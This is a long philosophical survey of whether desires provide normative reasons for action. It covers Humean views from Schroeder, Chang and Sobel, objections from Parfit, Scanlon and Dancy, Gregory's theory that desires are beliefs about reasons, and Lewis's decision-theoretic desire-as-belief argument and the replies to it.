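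The same undemanding standard seems to produce far too many reasons. Schroeder's imaginary Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, and his Aunt Margaret wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. It seems that Lucille has no reason to stake out victims and that Margaret has none to build a spacecraft in her garden. Schroeder replies that they do have reasons, but extremely weak ones, and that the way people talk about reasons makes weak ones hard to notice. If someone tells you there is a reason to do something, you assume she means one worth considering, especially if she doesn't say what it is. "You have a reason to eat your car" sounds plainly false. It sounds a little less absurd once the speaker adds that the car contains your daily allowance of iron, and less absurd still once she adds that this is about as weak as a reason can be.

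This reply works only if the reasons are weak even when the desires are strong. On the view that Schroeder calls Proportionalism, a reason's weight depends on how strong the desire is and how well the action promotes its object. This view implies that if Lucille wanted to be an axe-murderer above all else, she ought to stake out victims. Schroeder therefore separates the weight of a reason from the strength of the desire. A reason is weighty, he says, if it would be *correct* to give it a lot of weight in deliberation, however much weight anyone actually gives it. Further reasons determine what is correct, and the regress stops where all the remaining reasons are on one side.

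A review of *Slaves of the Passions* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* challenges this separation from within the theory. Suppose someone already has a 50 per cent chance of getting what he wants. An action that would raise the chance to 51 per cent promotes his desire and so gives him a reason to act, while one that would lower it to 49 per cent gives him none. He therefore has more reason to take the first action. The review argues that this ranking should hold whatever the starting chance, because the starting chance does not affect which action is the better means. A similar argument applies to the strength of desires. If someone prefers one thing to another, a Humean would naturally conclude that he has more reason to pursue the thing he prefers.

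The argument about chances is convincing for two means to the same end, but it doesn't show how much one desire counts against another. The argument about preference does bear on that. It is also harder for Schroeder to answer, because his account of desire appeals to what strikes and moves a person, and preferences predict this better than a bare list of wants does. *Why I'm Still a Proportionalist* also defends the link between the strength of a desire and the weight of the reason it gives, as the intuitive view for a Humean.

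A Humean thus has to choose between two awkward positions. If stronger desires give weightier reasons, a smoker with an overwhelming craving has a strong reason to smoke. If they do not, her reason to smoke may be no better than the reason to eat a car, and her wanting the cigarette has almost no influence on what she ought to do.

### Feeling like it

Ruth Chang holds that some reasons come from value and others from desire. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?* (2004) she defends a narrower claim than Schroeder's, about desires that involve a felt attraction. She argues that when someone feels like doing something, that fact can be a reason to do it because of how the attraction feels. A person out for a stroll may feel like turning left without thinking that the left-hand street is prettier or that she will enjoy it more.

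The claim that feeling like doing something is a reason in itself is easy to confuse with two others that a value-based theorist would accept: that doing what we feel like doing is usually pleasant, and that an unsatisfied urge is often uncomfortable and so worth satisfying to be rid of it. Suppose a smoker could take a pill that removed her urge at once and had no other effect. If her only reason to smoke is that her craving nags at her, the pill would serve her just as well as a cigarette. If feeling like smoking is a reason in itself, the pill would only remove that reason, without giving her what she has reason to pursue. Many cravings seem to nag in this way, so the stroller's inclination to turn left is a better example for Chang. But so little depends on which way the stroller turns that, as with Archer's falling branch, it is hard to tell a very weak reason from no reason.

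A system that felt nothing could not have the kind of reason Chang describes, however consistently it chose one thing over another. It could still have other reasons, since she does not think all reasons depend on feeling. A system's choices alone would not show that it felt like making them.

### Pleasure and matters of taste

David Sobel argues for desire-based reasons by appealing to choices that are purely matters of taste. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, illustrates the argument with a choice between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Someone reflects, finds that he wants chocolate, and orders it. If he has to justify the choice, he will naturally say that he wanted chocolate. Hardly anyone would say that chocolate objectively tastes better. A value-based theorist will probably say that he had reason to choose chocolate because he would enjoy it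 more, and enjoyment is good.

Sobel's answer relies on the desire-based theory of pleasure, according to which an experience is enjoyable because the person wants to be having it while she has it. Enjoyment does not seem to be a single sensation, because sunbathing and solving a Sudoku puzzle have no obvious feeling in common. It also does not seem to be a quality of each pleasant experience, as loudness is a quality of sounds. Fingernails on a chalkboard are excruciating to some people and do not bother others, and it is hard to believe that one group is mistaken about the sound. The smell of a perfume can also become unpleasant after an hour without changing. If the desire-based theory is right, a value-based theorist who appeals to enjoyment is also appealing to desire.

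Heathwood accepts this theory of pleasure but denies that it makes desires into reasons. The desire is one the customer will have later, while eating. The usual arguments for desire-based theories, including the one Williams uses against Owen's family, require a connection with what moves a person now, or would move him if he deliberated well, and a future desire may not move him now. Heathwood also argues that the desire is only part of what gives the reason. Knowledge may be good, and a belief must be true to count as knowledge, but it would be bizarre to conclude that making something true is always worthwhile. Similarly, the combination of an experience and a desire for it can be good even though the desire alone gives no reason.

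Heathwood's point about time is weaker against Sobel than against Williams, because Sobel thinks desire-based theorists are entitled to count future desires. Heathwood grants that the point has force only against those who rely on the usual arguments. His comparison with knowledge does not have this limit, but it brings him closer to Schroeder, since both say that a desire helps explain why someone has a reason without being the reason.

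They differ when people want something they will not enjoy, or will enjoy something they do not want. On Heathwood's view, a customer who will enjoy the chocolate has a reason to order it even if he does not want it now, while a customer who wants it but will not enjoy it has no such reason. The smoker is like the second customer. She expects no pleasure from smoking, so if enjoying an experience is wanting it while one has it, she must expect not to want the experience of smoking while she has it. So even if Sobel is right about ice cream, the example does not show that her craving gives her a reason to smoke, because it supports the importance of what people want when they get it, and her craving comes before she smokes.

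### Agony on a future Tuesday

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argues against desire-based theories by imagining someone who knows that a future event will cause him a period of agony. Even after ideal deliberation, this person does not want to avoid the agony, and it will not frustrate anything else he wants. A desire-based theory implies that he has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thinks that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, so he concludes that such theories are false.

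Parfit's example does not have to describe anyone real, because a theory of reasons is supposed to hold for any possible agent. Desire-based theorists therefore need a better reply than that nobody could vividly imagine agony without wanting to avoid it. Sobel gives one in *Parfit's Case Against Subjectivism* (2011). Part of what makes a sensation agony is that the person who has it intensely dislikes it, so the person in Parfit's example will have a desire-based reason to stop the pain once it starts. Sobel suggests that a desire-based theorist can add the principle that if someone will have a reason to get something later, he has a reason now to help bring it about.

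With that principle the theory gives the right answer about agony, but Heathwood argues that anyone who accepts reasons of this sort has accepted a value-based view. He cites Parfit's example of a smoker who does not care about her distant future and would not care even if she deliberated perfectly. If her later illness gives her a reason to stop smoking now, she has that reason whatever she cares about, and Williams denied that Owen had any reason of that kind.

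Parfit's other famous example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. He cares about his pains and pleasures as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday, although he knows that he will mind the pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, because an experience is just as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day.

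Sharon Street replies in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She accepts that if the man's attitudes were perfectly coherent, he would have no reason on Monday to care about Tuesday's pain. She argues that this is easier to accept once we work out in detail what such an agent would be like, instead of imagining an ordinary person with one odd quirk. He would know on Monday that by the next morning he would be desperate to cancel the operation, so he might have to arrange for someone to make him go through with it. Described this way, he seems less confused, but he also seems more like two people, one of whom makes the other suffer for his own convenience. It is not clear that this makes his choice any more reasonable.

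Both of Parfit's examples count against the claim that *all* reasons come from desires. The agony example is compatible with the claim that a desire can sometimes give a reason, so Chang can accept it without changing her view. Future Tuesday Indifference comes closer to challenging that claim, because the man's preference would have to count in favour of the worse operation. Parfit's argument from arbitrariness, as Heathwood reports it, is more direct. If a reason ultimately comes from a desire, the agent cannot have had a further reason for that desire, because the further reason would then be the real source. The desire is therefore arbitrary. Parfit says that theories resting on such desires are "built on sand", and asks how an arbitrary state could justify anything.

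Every chain of justification has to end somewhere, and a value-based theorist's may end with something like the goodness of enjoyment, which nothing further supports. But he can at least say that there is reason to want enjoyment, whereas the Humean has to say that there is no reason to have the desire on which everything else rests. Schroeder denies that desires need any such support. He thinks that to have a reason just *is* to have a desire that an action would promote, so he does not start from a general reason to satisfy desires that would itself need explaining. Anyone who finds this definition convincing will not be troubled that the basic desire is arbitrary, though Parfit would see that arbitrariness as a ground for rejecting the definition.

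### Smith's attempt to criticise basic desires

Michael Smith has tried for thirty years to answer the charge of arbitrariness while still explaining reasons in terms of desire. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people have normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would end up with the same intrinsic desires, that is, desires for things for their own sake. Agreement among actual people would not be enough. If everyone happened to want only pleasure, that would still be an accident, and everyone might have wanted something else.

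In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now says that his argument for this convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who resemble the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises, finds grounds to reject them, and arrives at a coherent set of beliefs and desires that conflicts with the other's. Smith would need to know already what is desirable to say which of them reasoned from good premises, but he had meant to determine what is desirable from the convergence of ideal reasoners.

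Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for instance, succeeds in living off its host. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, and Smith takes the ideal agent to be one that reliably does what it has most reason to do. He argues that if the Humean were right, an ideal agent could have intrinsic desires today that lead it to wreck its own plans for next year, and other agents could obstruct it at any time. Its success would be more secure if all ideal agents wanted everyone to have the ability to learn and to satisfy desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. Smith concludes that agents who lack these two desires are open to rational criticism.

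If this is right, the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has made a mistake that Street's answer leaves out. Smith's requirement covers an agent's own future as well as other people's, and the man interferes with what he will want on Tuesday when he books the agonising operation. Lucille's ambition violates the requirement more obviously.

It is less clear why the reliability of an agent's success should settle what its reasons are. If agents had a reason to do only what they found easiest, they would succeed very reliably, yet nobody would take this as evidence that they have no other reasons. Smith would presumably reply that such a theory explains too little of what we mean by a reason, but then his argument depends on more than reliability. He argues that his account is preferable to the Humean one, and defers the claim that it is the best account.

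Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves many desires uncriticised. Smith thinks that moral reasons hold for all agents capable of having normative reasons, whatever they want, but that other reasons depend on what each agent wants. A preference for chocolate can therefore give a reason. The smoker's craving might too, provided it fits with her other desires and does not interfere with anyone. It is most likely to interfere with her future self, since smoking may shorten her life.

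### What the views imply about independence

All of these views are compatible with the motivational claim that a desire can move someone who has no belief about the value of its object. Smith defends this claim most explicitly. He says a perverse agent may be moved by considerations that seem to her to count *against* what she does. He also thinks infants and many animals have intrinsic desires that move them.

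Williams supports the rationalising claim, because he says that the man who mistakes petrol for gin acts rationally relative to that mistake, and does not ask whether the man thinks gin is good. Schroeder's definition leaves the claim open, since it specifies which facts are reasons, not how things look to the agent. Chang's view fits the claim when the agent feels some attraction, but does not support it when she feels none.

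Schroeder gives the clearest support for the justifying claim, that such a desire can give a normative reason, though the reason may be too weak to matter. Williams allows the claim if the desire does not depend on a factual mistake and survives deliberation, but his argument shows only that reasons need motives. Chang supports the claim for felt attractions and Sobel for matters of taste, though Heathwood's reply limits Sobel's support to experiences people will want while they have them. Smith supports it for agents who can understand that they are open to criticism, so the child Uma's wish for ice cream could move her without giving her a normative reason. Street supports it least among those who tie reasons to an agent's attitudes. She traces reasons to what the agent values, and distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it, so the smoker may have no reason to act on a craving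 she does not endorse in any way.

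## Reasons from value alone, and desires as beliefs about value

Street's distinction between valuing something and merely wanting it implies that a craving gives little reason to act, and many philosophers think it gives none. Some accept that people can want what they do not believe to be good, but think that only value gives reasons, so wanting something adds no reason to pursue it. Others hold that a desire is itself a belief about value, which would mean that nobody wants anything without believing it is good in some way.

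### Value without desire

Quinn imagines a man who is disposed to turn on radios, but not because he wants to hear music or the news. The example shows what a desire would be like without any thought of value. Quinn denies that this disposition gives the man any reason to turn radios on. If Quinn is right, being disposed to do something does not justify doing it, and a natural explanation is that the man sees nothing worthwhile in what he does.

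A defender of desire-based reasons can reply that the man in Quinn's example has a mere disposition, not a desire. An action-based theorist cannot give this reply, since the man is disposed to do whatever he believes will turn radios on. Theories that tie desire to pleasure or attention can, because he takes no pleasure in a playing radio and the thought of one does not hold his attention. If the sound delighted him, he would plausibly have a reason, but a value-based theorist will say that the reason comes from the delight. If he merely couldn't stop thinking about silent radios, he would seem to have an obsession, and it would be no clearer that he had a reason to switch them on. So the reply answers Quinn's example but does not supply a case in which desire alone gives a reason. The example also does not count against Chang, who would add a felt attraction, or Stampe, who would add an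 appearance of goodness, because the man has neither.

T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion without using such an unusual example. In *Précis of what we owe to each other* (2003), he says that desires "almost never" provide reasons by giving people something to satisfy. He thinks a desire is a state in which *other* considerations seem to be reasons. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (Gregory, 2017) discusses Scanlon's example of finding himself looking eagerly at newspaper advertisements for computers. The features of the new models keep striking him as reasons to buy one, although his considered judgement is that he has no reason to.

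Scanlon's account of desire is close to Stampe's, but he draws a different conclusion about reasons. A new computer's speed might be a reason to buy it, but a buyer's being struck by its speed is not a further reason. Scanlon allows that a person's reasons may depend on subjective factors. If someone would enjoy a faster computer, that could give him a reason to buy it that a person who would never notice the difference doesn't have.

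### Dancy's argument that desires add nothing

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Scanlon and holds that wanting something is *never* a normative reason. His argument, as Darwall sets it out, depends on how far the person has reasons for the desire. Suppose a woman wants to learn Italian so that she can talk to her grandmother. The conversations are a reason to take lessons. If she also counted her desire to learn Italian as a reason, she would be counting the conversations twice.

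The other extreme is an urge, for which the person sees no reason. Dancy thinks it is hard to say that an urge, described this way, gives her a reason. Inclinations that are stronger than the person's reasons warrant fall between these extremes. Such an inclination has whatever support those reasons give it, and its extra strength adds no more reason to act than an urge would.

The point about counting twice is persuasive, but it covers only people who want things for reasons. The smoker has an urge, and a Humean will say that an urge is the kind of desire that gives a reason without needing one. Darwall acknowledges that Dancy does not try to argue from premises a Humean would accept. Dancy does mention one such argument, and credits the idea to Brad Hooker. Humeans say that people have no reason to have their basic desires. It seems to follow that nobody has a reason not to abandon such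 a desire, and then it is hard to see how merely having it could be a reason to satisfy it. Darwall replies that abandoning a desire usually gets in the way of satisfying it. A Humean can therefore say that someone who wants to climb a mountain has a reason not to abandon the desire, since abandoning it would make her less likely to make the climb.

Dancy also has to explain why we advise people on how to get things that we think they have no reason to want. A friend might tell the smoker that her cigarettes are in the drawer, so she ought to look there and not in the garden. This seems to imply that wanting a cigarette gives her a reason to open the drawer. Dancy answers that rationality requires a *combination*: if she is going to pursue a cigarette, she should do it in a way that works. She can meet this requirement by opening the drawer or by giving up the pursuit. The advice is therefore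 correct even if she has no reason to open the drawer, and Darwall agrees.

They disagree about whether a person's own point of view can have weight for her. Darwall first grants that a desire can be evidence of a reason. Someone who has forgotten why she wanted to visit a town may sensibly suppose that she had a good reason. Her desire is not a further reason, just as a belief whose grounds she has forgotten is not a further ground for itself.

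Darwall then describes a woman who is convinced that abortion is close to murder but is wavering because having a child would cause her serious hardship. She asks advice from someone who thinks an early abortion is permissible, and his arguments do not persuade her. Darwall thinks the adviser could now properly tell her not to have the abortion if that is how she really feels. The adviser thinks her conviction is false, so he can't be treating it as a sign of some reason they have both overlooked. Her integrity is at stake, and that gives her a reason she would not have had without the conviction. Darwall contrasts her conviction with a perceptual appearance, which someone can simply disregard once she knows it is an illusion. He argues that a person's convictions and desires belong to the standpoint from which she leads her life, and that she owes them some respect because they are hers.

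This is a good reply to Dancy's claim that such states never matter in themselves, but it does little to show that the smoker's craving is a reason to smoke. The woman in Darwall's example has a deep conviction, whereas the smoker has a craving that conflicts with what she thinks. If integrity gives the smoker a reason, it is probably a reason not to smoke. The reason in Darwall's example also doesn't come from the mere fact of wanting something, since he gives weight to the dislike of an adult who refuses her broccoli, but none in itself to the same dislike in a one-year-old.

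Finally, desires might provide independent reasons when two options are equally good. Suppose a woman has two equally good job offers and simply wants the one by the sea, without expecting to be happier there. Her desire seems to settle the matter, but a value-based theorist can answer that she was free to take either job, so her desire explains which one she took without giving her a reason to take it. As with Archer's falling branch, a coin toss could have settled the choice just as well.

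Suppose we try to measure the desire's weight by adding one pound to the inland job's salary. If the jobs were exactly equal before and the desire had no weight, she would now have to take the inland job. That seems absurd, but it would seem equally absurd if she had no preference. The better explanation of the absurdity is that nobody can compare jobs so finely that a pound decides between them. If so, the example does not show that her desire has any weight.

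### Gregory's theory that desires are beliefs

Gregory holds that to want to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it. If a man believes he has a reason to buy a scarf because he has lost his old one, then he wants to buy a scarf, and the belief and the desire are the same mental state. Believing he has some reason to buy it means only that he has some desire to, so he may also believe that he has a better reason to save his money. The theory applies directly only to desires to act, but Gregory assumes that other desires, such as a desire for peace, are desires to act so as to bring something about.

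The theory that desires are beliefs about value would solve a puzzle about moral motivation. Many philosophers find it plausible that moral judgements are beliefs, that moral judgements can move people to act, and that only desires can move people to act. These claims seem inconsistent, but they are consistent if some beliefs are desires. The theory also explains why people can often settle whether they want something, such as a trip to Tonga, by considering the reasons for it.

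Gregory's theory also offers an answer to whether people's reasons depend on their desires. On this theory, desires are beliefs about reasons, so the question is whether reasons depend on beliefs about reasons. Normative reasons do not, because the beliefs may be false. But what it is *rational* for someone to do does depend on what she believes she has reason to do, so a desire can make an action rational without justifying it.

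Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". If a shopping list doesn't match what is in the trolley, the shopper should change what is in the trolley, but if the shop's record of what he bought doesn't match, someone should correct the record. Desires are like the list and beliefs are like the record, so it may seem that no state could be both a desire and a belief. Gregory answers that one state can play both roles as long as it plays them towards different things. On this view, someone who wants to swim represents herself as having a reason to swim, and this should fit the facts about her reasons. The same state can also move her to swim, so that what she does fits her desire.

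### Why the belief concerns reasons and not goodness

Older versions of the view say that people want only what they believe to be good. Gregory (2013), in *The Guise of Reasons*, gives several examples in which this seems false. A miner votes to keep a doomed colliery open. He has no hope that the vote will save it, but says he is acting on principle. After a painful argument with his partner, Jeff wants to destroy a project that has taken up much of his recent life. He thinks this would be bad for him and good for nobody. But the miner can believe he has a reason to vote as he does, and Jeff may feel that the destruction would be fitting, so each believes that something counts in favour of his action.

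This matters for the smoker, because she is described only as believing that there is nothing *good* about the cigarette. Gregory can accept that she wants it, as long as she believes there is some reason to smoke it. If she denies that too, he can appeal to how people talk about very weak reasons. Joseph Raz describes Johnny, who slaps the bathwater because he is pretending to be a fish. Johnny might say that he is doing it for no real reason. Gregory thinks Johnny does believe he has a reason, but one so weak that mentioning it would mislead people. Schroeder gives the same explanation for why it sounds odd to say that someone has a reason to eat a car.

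This defence may face an objection that Gregory himself makes to the older view. He argues that if we decide what people believe to be good only by looking at what they want, the claim that they want only what they believe good explains nothing. The same is true of beliefs about reasons, so Gregory needs evidence for Johnny's belief besides the fact that he slaps the water. It might be enough that Johnny would stop if he thought the noise would wake the baby, since that suggests he is weighing something, though a mere impulse might also give way to a stronger concern for the baby.

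### Hunger, weakness of will and addiction

Gregory separates the feeling of hunger, which is mainly in the abdomen, from the desire to eat. On his account the desire is a belief and the feeling is not, so hunger is not a counterexample to the view that desires are beliefs, even though it comes over people whatever they think. People often want dessert when they are not hungry, and someone on a religious fast may be hungry but not want to eat, because she does not take her hunger as a reason to break the fast. People normally want to eat when they are hungry because they take hunger to be a reason to eat.

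Gregory's distinction between bodily feelings and desires works well for an empty stomach. It helps less with Shaw's Tom, who is still drawn to the cake by the look of its coating, because his case involves no bodily feeling to separate from the desire.

Weakness of will presents the opposite difficulty, since people seem to have beliefs about reasons without the matching desires. Sally knows that she has very good reasons to stop smoking but goes on smoking. Gregory thinks it would be hard to believe her if she said she would prefer to continue. In his view, she wants to stop, but this desire doesn't motivate her enough. He says desires have the power to motivate as beer has the power to make people drunk, and neither power always takes effect. He gives a similar explanation of people whose depression leaves them unmoved by what they see reason to do.

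Gregory also discusses Tabatha, who knows her teeth are in an awful state but insists that she does not want to go to the dentist. She might still ring the surgery and say, quite normally, "I want to see the dentist today". Gregory suggests that her first remark was about the pain, not the visit as a whole. Whichever theory is true, the example gives us reason not to take what people say about their desires too literally.

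Gregory gives several explanations for addiction, which he thinks may work together. Amy, a heroin addict, believes she has very little reason to take the drug but craves it strongly. Her desire for heroin may be weak, like the reason she believes she has, but move her far more than it should. She may want to avoid withdrawal. She may also be driven by a compulsion that is not a desire. The smoker expects no relief from her cigarette, so the wish to avoid withdrawal can't explain her behaviour. If she also believes there is no reason to smoke, it is hard to attribute even a weak desire to her, and compulsion becomes Gregory's most obvious explanation.

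Gregory makes a similar distinction for animals. Perhaps a cat that wants milk has a crude grasp of reasons, just as it has a crude grasp of what milk is. Or perhaps the cat has only drives, and we say it wants milk much as we say a car doesn't want to start. Gregory thinks the first description may fit chimpanzees and the second may fit salmon, with no definite answer for some species in between.

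### Contradictory beliefs

Even if desires are beliefs about reasons, a person's desires can conflict with what she says about value. She may be insincere, or she may leave out a reason because it is so weak. Gregory thinks Scanlon leaves out a weak reason in his example of wanting a new computer. Scanlon plainly thinks that a new computer would be faster and more fun, and he would presumably take one if it were free and easy to install. Gregory concludes that Scanlon has a weak desire to buy one and believes he has a weak reason to, though the desire keeps coming to mind.

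A desire can also conflict with a person's sincere belief, because people sometimes have contradictory beliefs. A man may believe that his office is on the third floor, and tell visitors so, but press the button for the fourth every morning because he also believes, without thinking about it, that his office is there. Similarly, the smoker may have concluded after careful thought that nothing counts in favour of smoking, but retain an older belief that a cigarette is the thing to have after dinner. She would then want the cigarette despite that conclusion, and could sincerely deny seeing any reason to smoke it.

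On Gregory's theory, the smoker's desire can be independent of what she says and of what she concludes on reflection, but not of everything she believes about value or reasons, because it is one of those beliefs. If she had no such belief, Gregory would say that she did not want to smoke, whatever made her reach for the packet. He can therefore accept the motivational claim for compulsions but must reject it for desires. He must also reject the rationalising claim, since on his theory a desire makes an action sensible only because it is a belief about reasons.

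It is hard to tell two contradictory beliefs from a belief combined with a different kind of state. The man who pressed the wrong button would normally correct his mistake if he noticed it. If the smoker notices the contradiction and still wants the cigarette, the supposed belief is unusually resistant to correction. Gregory can say that some beliefs are like this, or that what remains is a compulsion. But he needs a way to decide between these that does not simply depend on whether the case fits his theory.

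### Archer's objections

In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer tries to show that someone can believe they have a reason to do something without desiring to do it, and can desire to do something without believing they have a reason to do it. His example of the first is Sam, a psychopath who enjoys torturing small animals. Sam takes a required university course in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. The arguments convince him that he has a normative reason not to do what is morally wrong. He is now completely sure that he has a reason to stop torturing animals, but he feels no empathy or guilt and has no desire to stop. If being completely sure of something is enough for believing it, Sam believes he has a reason to stop even though he doesn't want to at all.

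Gregory could say that Sam does want to stop, but that his desire, like a depressed person's, has no effect. Archer answers that this possibility gives us no positive grounds for thinking that Sam has the desire. When people are not moved to do something, it is often simply because they do not want to do it. Someone could also deny that a person without moral emotions has genuine moral beliefs. Archer thinks this would not help, because if only beliefs that came with moral emotions counted as desires, Sam could not want to torture animals either. Archer also changes the example so that Sam believes that people frown on torturing animals and that this gives him a reason to stop. Believing that does not seem to require any special emotion.

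The example is strong because Sam would not care if he found that he had stopped smoking, whereas Sally would be glad. Gregory's best answer is probably to ask what Sam would do if he could stop without giving up any enjoyment, for instance if he discovered a harmless hobby that he liked just as much. If he would then choose the hobby because of the argument he had learned, he has a weak desire to stop. If he would be completely indifferent, we might wonder whether he believes that *he* has a reason or only that the argument in the lecture was sound. Archer can insist that Sam believes both. It is hard to see what could settle this, because the two sides start from different views about whether a belief about reasons must have any influence on choice.

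Archer's other objection concerns temptation. A woman believes that it would be wrong to sabotage a colleague's project, and she has accepted a philosophical argument that nobody has a reason to do what is wrong. Resenting her colleague's success, she is briefly tempted to do it, but the thought horrifies her and she resolves not to. If her temptation involves a desire, and a desire is a belief about reasons, then she believes both that she has a reason to sabotage the project and that she has none. Believing both would be irrational, but Archer thinks that merely being tempted does not make anyone irrational.

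Gregory can explain how someone wants both to smoke and not to smoke, because there can be a reason for each. It is harder for him to explain a desire that conflicts with a belief that there is *no* reason. Archer notes that replacing reasons with goodness does not help, since a person can be tempted by something she believes has no good in it. Gregory explains how people can want what they sincerely judge worthless by saying that they have contradictory beliefs. Archer objects that this makes everyone who has such a desire irrational, even someone who resists it easily.

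How serious this problem is depends on how common such temptations are. Gregory could say that the woman believes there is a very weak reason for sabotage, such as the satisfaction of seeing a rival fail, and has not fully absorbed the argument that wrong acts have nothing in their favour. That is believable if she has just learned the argument, but less so if she has lived by the principle for years and still has an occasional spiteful wish. An appearance theorist can say that sabotage briefly seems worthwhile to her although she does not believe it is, and that she is no more irrational than someone to whom a straight stick in water looks bent.

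### Lewis's result

David Lewis attacked the identification of desire with belief more mathematically. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999), first published in 1988, begins with a department that has to appoint either Neiss, your likeable and sensible old friend, or Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe appointing him would be best, all things considered. An anti-Humean says this belief moved you against your desire. Lewis, who defends the Humean view that only desires move people, answers that some desires are "warm" and others "cold". You have no enthusiasm for Meane, but you have a cold desire to appoint the best candidate.

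The anti-Humean might then say that the cold desire is just the belief. Lewis tests this with decision theory, which gives each statement a probability (how confident a person is that it is true) and a desirability (how much she would like it to be true). The desirability is an average over the different ways the statement could be true, weighted by how probable each one is.

Let A be any statement, such as "the department appoints Neiss", and let G be the statement that A would be good. Lewis argues against the thesis that, for every rational person, the desirability of A equals the probability of G. On this thesis, if she is 70 per cent sure that appointing Neiss would be good, its desirability for her is 0.7. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) and *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) both set out the simpler of Lewis's two proofs, published in 1996, which runs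 as follows.

1. Suppose that the desirability of A equals the probability of G, whatever evidence the person has.
2. Learning that A is true does not change A's desirability. That was already an average over the ways in which A could be true, and learning A rules out only ways in which it is false.
3. When the person learns A, her new probability for G should be her old probability for G *given* A. This is the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence.
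4. By step 1, her new desirability for A must equal this new probability.
5. Since the desirability has not changed, the probability of G given A must equal the probability of G before she learned A. In other words, A and G must be probabilistically independent, so that learning A tells her nothing about G.
6. Step 1 applies to any evidence she might have, so A and G must remain independent whatever she learns.

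The last requirement is impossible to meet in ordinary cases. Suppose A and G are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, so the four combinations of true and false are equally probable. She then learns only that at least one of them is true, which rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three equally probable. The last column of the table shows what happens if she then also learns A.

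| Combination | At the start | After learning "A or G" | After then learning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, G true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A true, G false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A false, G true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A false, G false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total probability of G** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

After she learns "A or G", the probability of G is 2/3, because G is true in two of the three remaining combinations. A is also true in two of the three, but G is true in only one of those two, so the probability of G given A is 1/2 and the two statements are no longer independent. The thesis now implies that the desirability of A is 2/3 and would fall to 1/2 if she learned A, but by step 2, learning A can't change its desirability.

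Learning that at least one of the statements is true makes her more confident that appointing Neiss would be good. But it does not make a good result more likely *if he is appointed*, because it does not change the relative probability of the two combinations in which he is appointed.

The result does not require probabilities of 0.5. If A and G are independent and an agent is uncertain about both, learning "A or G" always raises the probability of G and leaves the probability of G given A unchanged. The gap between these two probabilities can be large, so, as Hájek and Pettit point out, it would not help to say that desirability only roughly equals the probability of goodness. According to Campbell, Ruth Weintraub took the argument to imply subjectivism about ethics, and Oddie called it a massive problem for realism about value.

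### Ways to escape the result

Huw Price proposed the most direct repair. He says the desirability of A should equal the probability of G given A, which is 1/2 in every column of the table. This is also the more natural probability to consider when deciding whether one wants something, since what matters is how good it would be if it happened. Lewis replied, in Campbell's reconstruction, that Price's formula is actually a different theory, on which the desirability of A is the probability that something objectively good happens, given A. Any two rational people with the same initial probabilities and evidence would then have to want the same things. Lewis did not try to refute this theory, but he thought it was not what most anti-Humeans had in mind.

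Campbell thinks Price can resist this reply. Price's formula requires only that each rational person have some standard of goodness for measuring outcomes, not that they all share a single standard. Two equally rational people can therefore want different things.

Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof is unsound. From the thesis and Lewis's rule for averaging desirability, he derives that the probability of G must always equal the probability that something good happens given A. G would then already be conditional on A, so Lewis would not be entitled to start by treating A and G as separate statements that could be true in any combination. But Lewis had argued elsewhere that no statement's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis could use that earlier argument to show that the thesis is incoherent, but says that this would be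 a different objection and that the earlier argument is controversial.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives a better reason not to worry about the thesis, which is that neither Humeans nor anti-Humeans needed it. He says that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness, which is the average goodness of its possible results, weighted by their probability. Suppose a patient can have only one of two treatments. The first has a 0.9 chance of curing a mild rash, and the second has a 0.5 chance of restoring her sight. On the thesis, she would want the first more because it is more likely to do some good, but almost anyone would want the second more because sight is worth much more than clear skin. Expected goodness gives this result and is consistent with decision theory. Broome thinks both sides should accept it, so it does not decide between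 them.

In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that step 2 of the proof is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using. The step might fail if we think of desirability as the value of a piece of news. Good news has no further value to someone who already knows it, so learning A could reduce A's desirability to zero. But Bradley and Stefánsson also refute, without relying on step 2, every version of the thesis on which there are only two levels of goodness. This supports Broome's view that an acceptable version has to allow for degrees.

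Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek proved a stronger form of Lewis's result in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), then suggested several ways an anti-Humean could avoid it. She could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause, not by what it would be evidence for. She could also say that the result applies only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory lacks the means to express her view. Lewis was himself a causal decision theorist, but Hájek and Pettit explain that he did not think this affected his proof, because he used causal decision theory only to evaluate choices. He thought the older theory correctly measured how desirable it is for something to be the case. The appeal to idealisation is more promising for a theory of actual people, because few people have exact probabilities for anything, and fewer revise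 them by the Bayesian rule.

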